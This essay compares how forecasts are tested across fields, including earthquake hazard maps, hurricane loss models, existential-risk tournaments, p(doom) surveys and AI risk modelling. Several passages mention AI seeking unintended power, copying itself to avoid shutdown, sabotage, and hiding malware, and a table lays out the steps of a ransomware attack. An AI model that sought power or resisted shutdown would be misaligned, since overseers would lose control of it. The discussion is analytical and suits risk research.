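Seismologists can test a hazard map without waiting centuries by checking it at thousands of places at once. Stein, Spencer and Brooks describe the usual method in *Metrics for Assessing Earthquake-Hazard Map Performance*. Researchers find the strongest shaking recorded at each site during a given period, calculate the share of sites where it exceeded the mapped level, and compare that with the share the map implies for that period.

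In *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?*, Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues (2024) brought together such comparisons for five countries.

| Map | Return period | Length of record | Sites expected to exceed the map | Sites that did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 475 years | 162 years | 29% | 6% |
| Japan | 475 years | 510 years | 66% | 27% |
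| Nepal | 475 years | 379 years | 55% | 7% |
| France | 475 years | 507 years | 66% | 34% |
| Italy | 2,500 years | 1,008 years | 33% | 3% |

All five maps seemed to predict too much shaking. Simulations suggest that a sound map is as likely to predict too little shaking as too much, so five sound, independent maps would all predict too much only about 3% of the time. The researchers therefore looked for something the five comparisons had in common.

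Earthquake hazard maps seemed to forecast more damage than they really did because of the way researchers compared them with the historical record. Most of that record consists of written accounts of damage, which researchers grade on a scale of intensity. The maps forecast physical quantities such as ground acceleration, so researchers need an equation to convert these into intensities. The usual equations work well for typical shaking. For the above-average shaking that mostly determines the maps, they give intensities that are too high, by as much as one unit on the scale according to Salditch and Stein (2024), in *Why Seismic Hazard Models Appear to Overpredict Historical Shaking Observations*.

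Correcting the equations reduced the gap in California by 40–70%. On the 475-year map, that is equivalent to raising the share of sites where shaking exceeded the mapped level from 6% to between 15% and 22%, still below the expected 29%. Missing records of smaller earthquakes accounted for about 10–15% of the gap, and allowing for local geology tended to make it larger. Salditch and colleagues conclude that they have no evidence of a systematic fault in hazard modelling.

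That conclusion is better supported for California than for the other four countries. They expect the same correction to help there but have not shown how much. The episode also shows how much can go wrong between making a forecast and testing it. Before the correction, a reader of the five comparisons could reasonably have concluded that building codes were too strict.

Instruments avoid the problem because they record acceleration directly. *Testing three seismic hazard models for Italy via multi-site observations* used about 50 years of records from 143 Italian stations. All three models overpredicted how often shaking would exceed the levels with the shortest return period, but they agreed with the records at longer return periods. This agreement is only weak evidence for the models, because very strong shaking was so rare in those 50 years that almost any reasonable model would have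 passed.

Pooling sites also gives less information than the number of sites suggests, because a single earthquake can shake hundreds of them. In *Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations*, Vanneste, Stein and colleagues (2018) simulated earthquake histories for an area and compared them with a map made from the same assumptions. The map was right on average, but individual histories varied widely, and the occasional large earthquake produced far stronger shaking than the map showed.

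### Earthquakes in the wrong places

Hazard maps have also understated the danger from some real earthquakes. The 2008 Wenchuan earthquake in China and the 2010 Haiti earthquake struck on faults that maps had shown as low hazard. The Japanese earthquake of March 2011 was much larger than the national map had allowed for. A map can predict too much shaking at most sites and far too little at a few, so these disasters need not contradict the finding that maps predict too much shaking.

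Defenders of the maps reply that unlikely events sometimes happen. Even a perfect map implies that some sites will shake more strongly than it shows, and people will naturally talk about those sites afterwards. Stein and colleagues answer that officials act as if they suspect the maps were wrong, since nobody recalculates a lottery's odds just because somebody won. Japan raised the hazard along its coasts after 2011, and Italy revised its 1999 map after an earthquake in 2002.

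The geophysicist Robert Geller went further, arguing that a map showing the same hazard everywhere would be better. He noted that every earthquake that had killed ten or more people in Japan since 1979 struck a place with a relatively low official probability. Choosing earthquakes by death toll may favour his case, because people who believe they are safe may prepare less and so suffer more deaths. But his criticism concerns where the map puts the danger, which the total share of sites exceeding the mapped level doesn't measure. A map that expects 10% of sites to exceed that level passes the test if about 10% do, even if they exceed it fivefold or the map puts the danger in the wrong places.

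### Five years of hurricanes

Catastrophe models are similarly hard to test. Karen Clark's success with Hurricane Andrew had not tested her model's estimate of how often such storms occur, but a test of frequency estimates began in 2006. The 2004 and 2005 hurricane seasons had cost insurers more than $80 billion, and the three main modelling companies, AIR, EQECAT and RMS, responded with "near-term" models. According to Clark (2009), these estimated hurricane frequency for roughly the next five years instead of relying on the long-term record.

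The next few years were quiet. Clark, who by then ran a consulting firm, calculated that the three models implied total insured losses of $48.8–54.6 billion for 2006 to 2009. Actual losses were $13.3 billion, according to the trade website PropertyCasualty360 (2010). The site's *Near Term Models Misjudge Hurricane Losses by Billions* (2011) reported that the models overestimated losses by as much as $53 billion over the full five years. Pielke (2011), a critic of disaster forecasts, quotes the conclusion of Clark's firm that the models had shown no skill at projecting near-term losses.

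RMS objected that Clark had misunderstood its model. It told PropertyCasualty360 (2011) that the model estimated the average number of landfalls per year over a rolling period and did not predict how many hurricanes would strike in five particular years. The distinction is fair, but insurers bought the estimates to set prices and buy reinsurance for those years.

The $53 billion makes the near-term models look worse than the evidence justifies. Clark's calculation used a long-term average of $10 billion a year, or $50 billion over the five years. Actual losses were about $15 billion, so the older method would have overestimated them by about $35 billion. Most of the miss therefore came from five unusually quiet years, and the rest from the higher near-term rates.

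Such a period provides only weak evidence for choosing between two rates. Suppose the long-term record suggests that severe hurricanes strike 0.6 times a year, and a near-term model raises this by a third, to 0.8. Five years with just one severe hurricane are about twice as likely under the long-term rate. Eighty years without a nuclear war favor an annual probability of 0.1% over 1% by the same ratio. Although hurricanes are far more common than nuclear wars, the two hurricane rates are harder to tell apart because they are much closer together. The result also depends on which period is chosen. Clark's firm noted that the decade from 2001 had an average number of landfalls, because the violent seasons of 2004 and 2005 balanced the quiet ones that followed.

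Clark was right that the models had shown no skill. The companies had asked insurers to accept higher rates, and five years of results did not support those rates. But five years of results were also too few to prove the higher rates wrong.

### A tournament about the end of the world

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out whether short-term accuracy could help decide between long-term estimates. From June to October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (existential risks are those that threaten humanity's survival). About half of the 169 participants were experts, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. According to the institute, the rewards encouraged them to forecast accurately and to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more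 accurate.

The questions covered nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence, and some extended to 2100. Superforecasters gave much lower estimates of catastrophic risks than experts did, a gap that the institute's research director discusses in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. But both groups expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030. They also forecast whether nuclear weapons would cause significant casualties by then, so researchers can start checking the pandemic and nuclear forecasts in 2030.

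The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that already had known answers. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. For example, machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but experts had expected 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million.

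Overall, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, and weak evidence suggested that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

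The no-change rule did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. A rule that always predicts no disaster scores very well on such questions until a disaster happens, which is when people most need a forecast.

The institute had hoped to learn whether more accurate forecasters held a particular view of long-term risk, but the correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of the various risks were all close to zero. Skill may still matter in long-term forecasting. Thirty-eight questions measure it only roughly, and the participants were similar in accuracy, so a real connection might not have appeared. For now, neither the people who fear a catastrophe nor those who think it very unlikely can cite their short-term scores as evidence that they are right.

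### Testing the parts

Even when a whole estimate can't be tested, some of its components may be. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of a crisis, the first step in the earlier invented chain, at 10% a year, and another puts it at 2%. If eight of the past 80 years had crises, that record would be about 850 times as likely under the first estimate as under the second. The same 80 years can barely distinguish between two estimates of the chance of nuclear war that differ tenfold.

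The final step is still the hardest to test, because eight crises at a 20% chance each would produce fewer than two cases of fighting on average, far too few to check whether 5% is right. So an analyst can pass every available test and still be wrong about nuclear war by a factor of ten. Testing the steps separately is most useful when experts disagree about an early one, because the evidence can then resolve part of their disagreement.

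*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes forecasting tournaments that hold forecasters accountable for short-term accuracy while asking questions that bear on humanity's long-term survival. For instance, a question about whether two nuclear powers will exchange fire next year should reveal more about someone's estimate of the risk of nuclear war than a question about an election.

Near misses provide more cases, but someone has to decide how they relate to the disaster. Seismologists can extrapolate from small earthquakes to large ones because both follow the Gutenberg–Richter rule over a wide range of sizes. Nobody has found such a rule linking false alarms to nuclear wars. Rowe and Beard cite an estimate by Barrett and colleagues that put the annual probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at anywhere from 0.001% to 7%, a 7,000-fold range. Sixty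 years without such a war is evidence against the top of that range, because a steady 7% risk would have left only about a 1% chance of that outcome, but it is too short a record to distinguish 0.001% from 0.1%.

Even a wide range may be enough for some decisions. Rowe and Beard distinguish between predicting a disaster and setting priorities. A government or insurer may need an accurate figure to predict a disaster, but to set priorities it may only need to know which of two disasters is more likely. Rowe and Beard also warn against dismissing a risk because its range is wide.

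An organiser can check experts' estimates for consistency as soon as they answer. Lugar's respondents gave a median chance of 15% for a major chemical attack within five years and also 15% within ten. If the risk were the same in both halves of the decade, 15% in the first five years would imply about 28% over ten. Medians need not follow this rule exactly, and three fewer people answered the ten-year question, but the averages show a similar mismatch. On the same assumption, the five-year average implies 36% over ten years, while the experts gave 30.5%. For nuclear attack, the five-year average implies 30.1%, close to the 29.2% they gave. An organiser who noticed the mismatch on chemical weapons could have asked the experts whether they expected the danger to fall or had not thought about the difference between the two periods.

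A consistent set of numbers can still be wrong. The two experts who put the annual risk at 1% and 0.1% could each convert their figures correctly to any time span and still disagree tenfold about the annual risk.

It is harder to get different methods to agree. Bunn's analysis put the chance of nuclear terrorism within a decade at 29%, while an analysis by the political scientist John Mueller put the chance of success at less than one in a million per attempt. The different units can't account for the disagreement, because at one in a million per attempt, terrorists would have to make about 340,000 attempts in ten years to reach a 29% chance of success. Scouras finds this discouraging for anyone who hopes that more analysis will lead experts to agree, although readers can at least see from the analyses which assumptions the experts differ on.

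When methods agree, their independence matters as much as the agreement itself. The simulated and historical estimates of pandemic risk, for example, drew partly on the same history. Agreement can also mislead in comparisons of hazard maps with records of shaking. Different agencies had mostly developed the maps and the records separately, yet all five comparisons seemed to show the same error, much of which probably came from the conversion equations they shared.

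## How do AI risk researchers report their judgments?

AI risk researchers have no base rate to start from, because no AI system has caused a catastrophe on the scale they worry about. Many AI researchers still state odds in surveys and interviews, though nuclear strategists in the same position seldom do. A few AI researchers derive their odds from a chain of premises. The companies that build the most capable models mostly describe the danger in words.

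### Personal probabilities

AI researchers call a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe their "p(doom)". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures of 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, 46% for the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI.

AI risk researchers may not all be forecasting the same event. "Doom" can mean that everyone dies, that humans permanently lose control of their future, or something vaguer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio on a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". It also quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance of things going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization as a whole at 10–25%. Neither remark includes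 a deadline or makes clear whether anyone survives.

People also disagree about what counts as a high figure. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, replied that this was about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic. They use the story to argue that such numbers are a poor way to communicate. But without the number, nobody would have noticed that Khan and her listeners understood "optimist" so differently.

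### One catastrophe, several wordings

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in autumn 2023. The survey invited people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part. Participants received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

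| Cause in the question | Answers | Average | Median | Width of the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 19 points |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 29 points |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 19.9 points |

The second question received higher answers than the first, though it should have received lower ones because losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause the catastrophe. Different people answered each question, but the gap between the averages is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it, and the same thing happened in the 2022 survey. Naming a cause may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

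Participants also had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. On average, they gave 9% to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". This outcome is broader than the one in the first question, and participants had already assumed the machines would exist, so the average should if anything have been above 16.2%. People seem to give a catastrophe a lower probability when they must also give probabilities to the alternatives. Similarly, Friedman's security officials gave pairs of opposite statements probabilities that added up to 110%.

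Other changes of wording can have much larger effects. Grace and colleagues mention a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the question was asked. Those who saw example odds of unlikely events gave much lower estimates.

Critics also worry that people who fear AI were more likely to take part. Grace and colleagues checked this for the journal version of their paper and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This suggests that traits such as seniority did not skew the sample much, but it can't show whether the 85% who didn't respond had the same opinions as those who did.

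Participants who had thought more about AI risk gave higher figures. Learning about the arguments may make people more worried, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study them. A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many AI experts had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. Some low answers may therefore come from people who have not considered the arguments for high ones.

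### Newer surveys

The organisers ran the survey again in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025 still described the results as "coming soon". Other groups have asked about nearer or smaller disasters.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. For each of 24 risks, they estimated the chance of a catastrophe within five years if nobody took further precautions. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance, and the highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

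A catastrophe here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or harm to society on a similar scale, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. A repeat of Hurricane Andrew could cost insurers almost $100 billion, so the definition includes events far less severe than extinction. The 24 answers are also hard to combine into a total. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 21.5% if the risks overlapped completely, but at least 85% if the 18 larger ones were independent. Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

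The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The experts gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it occurred, would come by 2031. Together these imply a chance of about 15% by 2031. Saeri's experts gave a higher figure to a single risk over roughly the same period, although their threshold was 1 million deaths. Their definition also included harm to institutions, and their figure is an average, which a few high answers can pull up. Even so, a reader who saw only one of these surveys would misjudge how far experts agree.

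The institute also asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI improves between now and 2030.

| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

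To combine the rows, a reader needs the probability of each kind of progress. In an earlier report, experts on the same panel predicted that 23% of the panel would describe progress as rapid in 2030. The report's wording made this look like the probability of rapid progress, but someone could be sure that progress will fall short and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute reworded the result after criticism, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*.

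*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) reported the answers of 241 AI models to the first question in the researcher survey. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers gave. The agreement among the models is weak evidence about the risk, because they learned from much of the same writing.

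### Eight weeks of argument

Participants in the 2022 Persuasion Tournament estimated the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. The median was 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk generally. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that months of discussion barely changed anyone's mind. The people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

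The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller exercise that the organisers ran later. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

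| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why their views changed so little. They agreed that very capable AI was coming this century, but disagreed about how soon it would far surpass humans in everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

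This came from different starting points, as each side was in effect reasoning from a different set of past cases. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

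One of the most useful questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics wanted to see such a demonstration before they worried more, and the concerned participants would have been relieved if there wasn't one. But on average, learning the answer to even one of the best questions would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

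The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so the gap between them is wider than it would be between two typical experts. The lack of movement in their estimates is more informative than the gap. If 80 hours of discussion hardly changes an estimate, the estimate probably comes mostly from what the person believed beforehand.

### Multiplying six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) considers one route to disaster by 2070, in which AI systems that can plan and act in the world seek power that nobody meant them to have. Carlsmith splits the argument into premises that readers can assess separately, and gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true.

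| Premise | Probability | Product so far | Total if this premise is 10 points lower | Total if it is 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 21% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 14% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
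| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 4.6% | 5.4% (at 100%) |

Moving the probability of any one premise by 10 points changes the overall estimate of about 5% only modestly. Lowering all six by 10 points cuts it to 1.6%, and raising them all by the same amount (the last only to 100%) lifts it to 12.7%. Hardly anyone could justify choosing 65% over 55% or 75% for a premise like the first, so we can't tell from the argument whether the risk is nearer 2% or 12%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

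Splitting the estimate into steps does let critics dispute a specific premise. In the 2023 survey, researchers judged how likely it was that at least some advanced AI systems would have each of 11 traits by 2043. They rated "take actions to attain power" the least likely, and it was the only trait whose median answer was below an even chance. Someone who shares that doubt can lower the probability of the fourth premise without changing the others. But the product of the steps, like Hellman's chain for a Cuban crisis, omits every other route to disaster.

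Multiplying probabilities also gives odd results when the probabilities are very uncertain. Suppose a disaster needs three steps, and each is equally likely to have a true chance of 10% or 90%. Multiplying the three averages of 50% gives 12.5%. But in half of the eight possible combinations, the true total is below 1%. The average total is high mainly because of the one combination in which every step has a 90% chance.

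In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates uses this kind of reasoning to reach a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, and argues that the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. He considers averages misleading in such cases, and they can be for someone who wants to know what the world is probably like. But anyone deciding on precautions now should still use the average because, as with the two possible jars of marbles, the dangerous combination might be the real one.

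### "Very low but not negligible"

In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a statement urging the world to make it "a global priority" to reduce the danger that AI wipes out humanity. The statement contained no odds. AI companies' reports on their own models also rely on words. In its February 2026 report on sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic assessed the risk that the model's own misguided actions would contribute to a later catastrophe and called it "very low but not negligible".

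The company didn't give a range of percentages for "very low." A reader could reasonably take it to mean anything from 5–20%, which is what "very unlikely" means on the American intelligence scale, down to one in a million, the chance allowed by the one-point safety rule for nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's phrase "very low" doesn't contradict Amodei's 10–25%, because the report covers one model and Amodei was talking about the whole future of AI. But without knowing how low "very low" is, readers can't tell whether the combined risk from many such models would be trivial or would reach Amodei's range.

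The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned from a large group of independent experts, gave no percentages when it described disagreement about losing control over AI in its first full edition, in January 2025. It said that some experts consider a loss of control in the next several years implausible, others think it likely, and others see a "modest-likelihood risk" that deserves attention because it would be so severe. The 2026 edition also did not settle on a likelihood.

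AI companies use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities as "High" or "Critical". The ratings describe what a model could do or help someone do, not how likely harm is. Using thresholds this way resembles Neustadt and Fineberg's advice to ask experts what evidence would make them change course. Testers can often check whether a model has a capability, but no one can check whether a p(doom) estimate is right.

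A threshold can still depend on a forecast. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, and the threshold applies if the company observes or expects the speed-up. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models.

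Acting on an expectation makes sense if safeguards take time to prepare. But the filing's statement gives no probability, so outsiders can't tell whether the company thought the speed-up slightly more likely than not or almost certain, and nobody can later score the judgment against what happens.

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each major risk. They may give these estimates in numbers, words or a mixture of the two, and the code's own examples include a score of "moderate" and a probability of "unlikely". Insurers have no such choice under Solvency II, which specifies a 1-in-200 loss.

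### Too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. They don't object to assigning probabilities to unique events, or to making such forecasts as research. Their first premise is that a democratic government owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom, and a number alone doesn't provide one. If somebody announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for the evidence.

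A forecaster could support a figure with past cases, a theory, or personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor find no useful past cases. They think we can learn nothing from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The blogger titotal adds, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction. But that estimate would be based on current technology, and people are worried about what comes later.

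Astronomers can use theory to extrapolate from the thousands of small asteroid impacts they have observed to large ones, much as seismologists do with earthquakes. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern the technology, and nobody has a reliable model of either.

That leaves judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to the wide spread of answers in the Persuasion Tournament. They also read the participants' explanations and found speculation that anyone might offer, such as the idea that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to help its computers run.

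A strong track record might make up for a weak explanation, but they argue that it can't reveal who exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. If the two forecasters answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a trillion questions for the Brier score to identify the better one reliably.

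The figure of a trillion is so high largely because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out and about 80,000 questions would be enough, or about 800 if every event had a chance below 1%. A tournament could manage that, so it could identify people who inflate small probabilities in general, but it couldn't show that forecasting skill carries over to AI extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that being excellent at forecasting elections doesn't earn someone special trust about aliens.

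They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people in the AI safety community can signal commitment by giving a high p(doom). Some scoring rules also impose an unlimited penalty on a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, which encourages people to guess too high. Because an estimate of even a 1% chance of billions of deaths could justify drastic measures, they want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

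Aryeh Englander replied in a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, or that they would probably increase the danger, as the essay also claims. In a note to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the burden of proof lies with those who want to limit freedom. That principle concerns who has to justify a policy and provides no evidence that the risk is small. Safety rules often put the burden on the builder instead, as the one-point rule for nuclear weapons does.

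People who publish forecasts defend them on more modest grounds. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute told 80,000 Hours that people will discuss existential risks anyway, so it is useful to record forecasts and track how beliefs change. Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus when she wrote *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, argues that probabilities make it possible to see who consistently predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept much of this, because they support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects. The two sides disagree about whether accuracy on those questions should give anyone's p(doom) more weight, and the tournament's results so far show almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and long-term estimates.

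Others avoid a single figure for different reasons. One reader of the essay pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how much a policy would change the risk. For an asteroid, that means comparing the danger with and without an attempt to deflect it. For AI, it is unclear what doing nothing would mean, because companies already try to make their systems controllable so that they can sell them.

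Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that the uncertainty comes much more from ignorance than from randomness, and that a single probability does not show how much comes from each. An expert with strong evidence on both sides and an expert with almost no evidence could both answer 25%. Lohn would keep asking experts for numbers, but would also ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe.

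## What could AI risk researchers take from the other fields?

A p(doom) figure on its own leaves out much of what a reader needs to use it, such as the deadline, the assumptions and the strength of the evidence. Other fields routinely report these things, and AI researchers could copy several of their methods. None fits perfectly, because most depend on records or tests that AI research lacks.

### Practices to borrow

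Japan's earthquake committee publishes two probability ranges for the Nankai Trough because it can't tell which of its models is better. AI researchers could likewise publish an estimate built from a chain of premises, such as Carlsmith's, beside one based on how past technologies changed the world. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report an emerging consensus in favour of using several models, after a workshop with 22 experts. Two models can give different estimates of the total damage and still rank precautions in the same order, which may be all a government needs to know. Researchers could also average the models' results, as weather forecasters do. But forecasters give more weight to models that have predicted well, and no model of AI catastrophe has such a record. Someone would have to choose the weights by judgment, so readers should see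 the separate results as well as the average.

AI companies could adopt intelligence analysts' fixed scale of probability phrases and their separate rating for confidence. Readers would then know what range Anthropic meant by "very low but not negligible". The American scale stops at 1%, so an AI version would need more steps at the bottom, perhaps one phrase for 0.1–1%, another for 0.01–0.1%, and so on. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) report in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), which borrows its approach from nuclear and aerospace engineering, already uses likelihood bands that span orders of magnitude. Confidence ratings might be less informative than they are in intelligence, because almost every judgment about future AI would rate "low". Researchers could instead report how far they expect an estimate to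 move after another year of evidence, which is one of the meanings of confidence that Friedman and Zeckhauser distinguish.

Epidemiologists label their scenarios as scenarios. In 2009, even a health agency's spokesman mistook a middling swine flu scenario for the worst case, which suggests that the label should also show how severe the scenario is compared with the alternatives. Estimates of AI risk have a similar problem. Jackson and colleagues warn that many current ones may be lower bounds, because each covers only some of the ways AI could cause harm. Pandemic scenarios start from a mechanism that scientists understand well, but AI researchers often have to imagine the mechanism too, so even a long list of AI scenarios may omit the one that happens.

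AI regulators could learn from insurers to look at losses of every size. California's 2025 law on advanced AI defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. This single threshold puts 51 deaths and 5 million deaths in the same category. An insurer's exceedance curve would give the separate chances of more than 50 deaths, more than 10,000 and more than a million.

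Regulators could also copy insurers, who charge more when a probability is uncertain. If the limit on some risk were 0.1% a year, a developer with weak evidence might have to show an estimate of at most 0.05%. Stating this margin openly is better than inflating the probability, because readers can see how much of the figure is caution. The comparison with insurance fails for the worst disasters, though, because an insurer's risk charge funds capital to pay claims, and no amount of capital could compensate people for extinction.

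In the Carnegie workshops on nuclear escalation, participants gave a conditional probability for each step, and the organisers reported how widely the answers varied. Doing the same with an argument about AI would show which premises people disagree about most. Steps that depend on each other would still be hard to estimate. Two steps that each have a 50% chance both happen 25% of the time if they are independent and 50% of the time if they always occur together. Most current AI risk models assume independence, according to Jackson and colleagues, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling these dependencies quickly gets harder as inputs are added, since five inputs form 10 pairs and ten form 45.

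Seismologists in California handed their forecasting code to a testing centre and could not alter a forecast afterwards. Before releasing a model, an AI developer could give an outside body dated predictions, such as how many serious cases of misuse it expects to find within six months. But the developer would also be looking for the misuse, and could make a low prediction come true by looking less hard, so the outside body would need its own way to count cases.

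### From a test score to a dollar figure

Researchers have already combined several of these methods to model cyberattacks. An early attempt, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), linked one benchmark (a standard test of AI models) to one part of an attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) then modelled nine kinds of attack, from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a powerful state.

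They began with a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In one scenario, criminal gangs steal and encrypt the data of small and medium-sized companies and demand a ransom. A gang has to complete every step of the attack, and the researchers estimated the chance of each step given that the earlier ones had worked.

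| Step | Low estimate | Most likely | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Run malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gain wider access rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Map the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Reach other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collect data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Control the malware remotely | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Send the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypt files and block recovery | 60% | 80% | 90% |
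| All nine (product) | 0.1% | 6.4% | 43% |

If ten gangs each make 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success per attempt and about $0.8 million in damage per success, the expected damage is about $102 million a year. Most of the damage is the cost of recovery, about $650,000 per successful attack. Ransoms add about $165,000 on average, because the researchers assumed that 30% of victims pay about $550,000 each.

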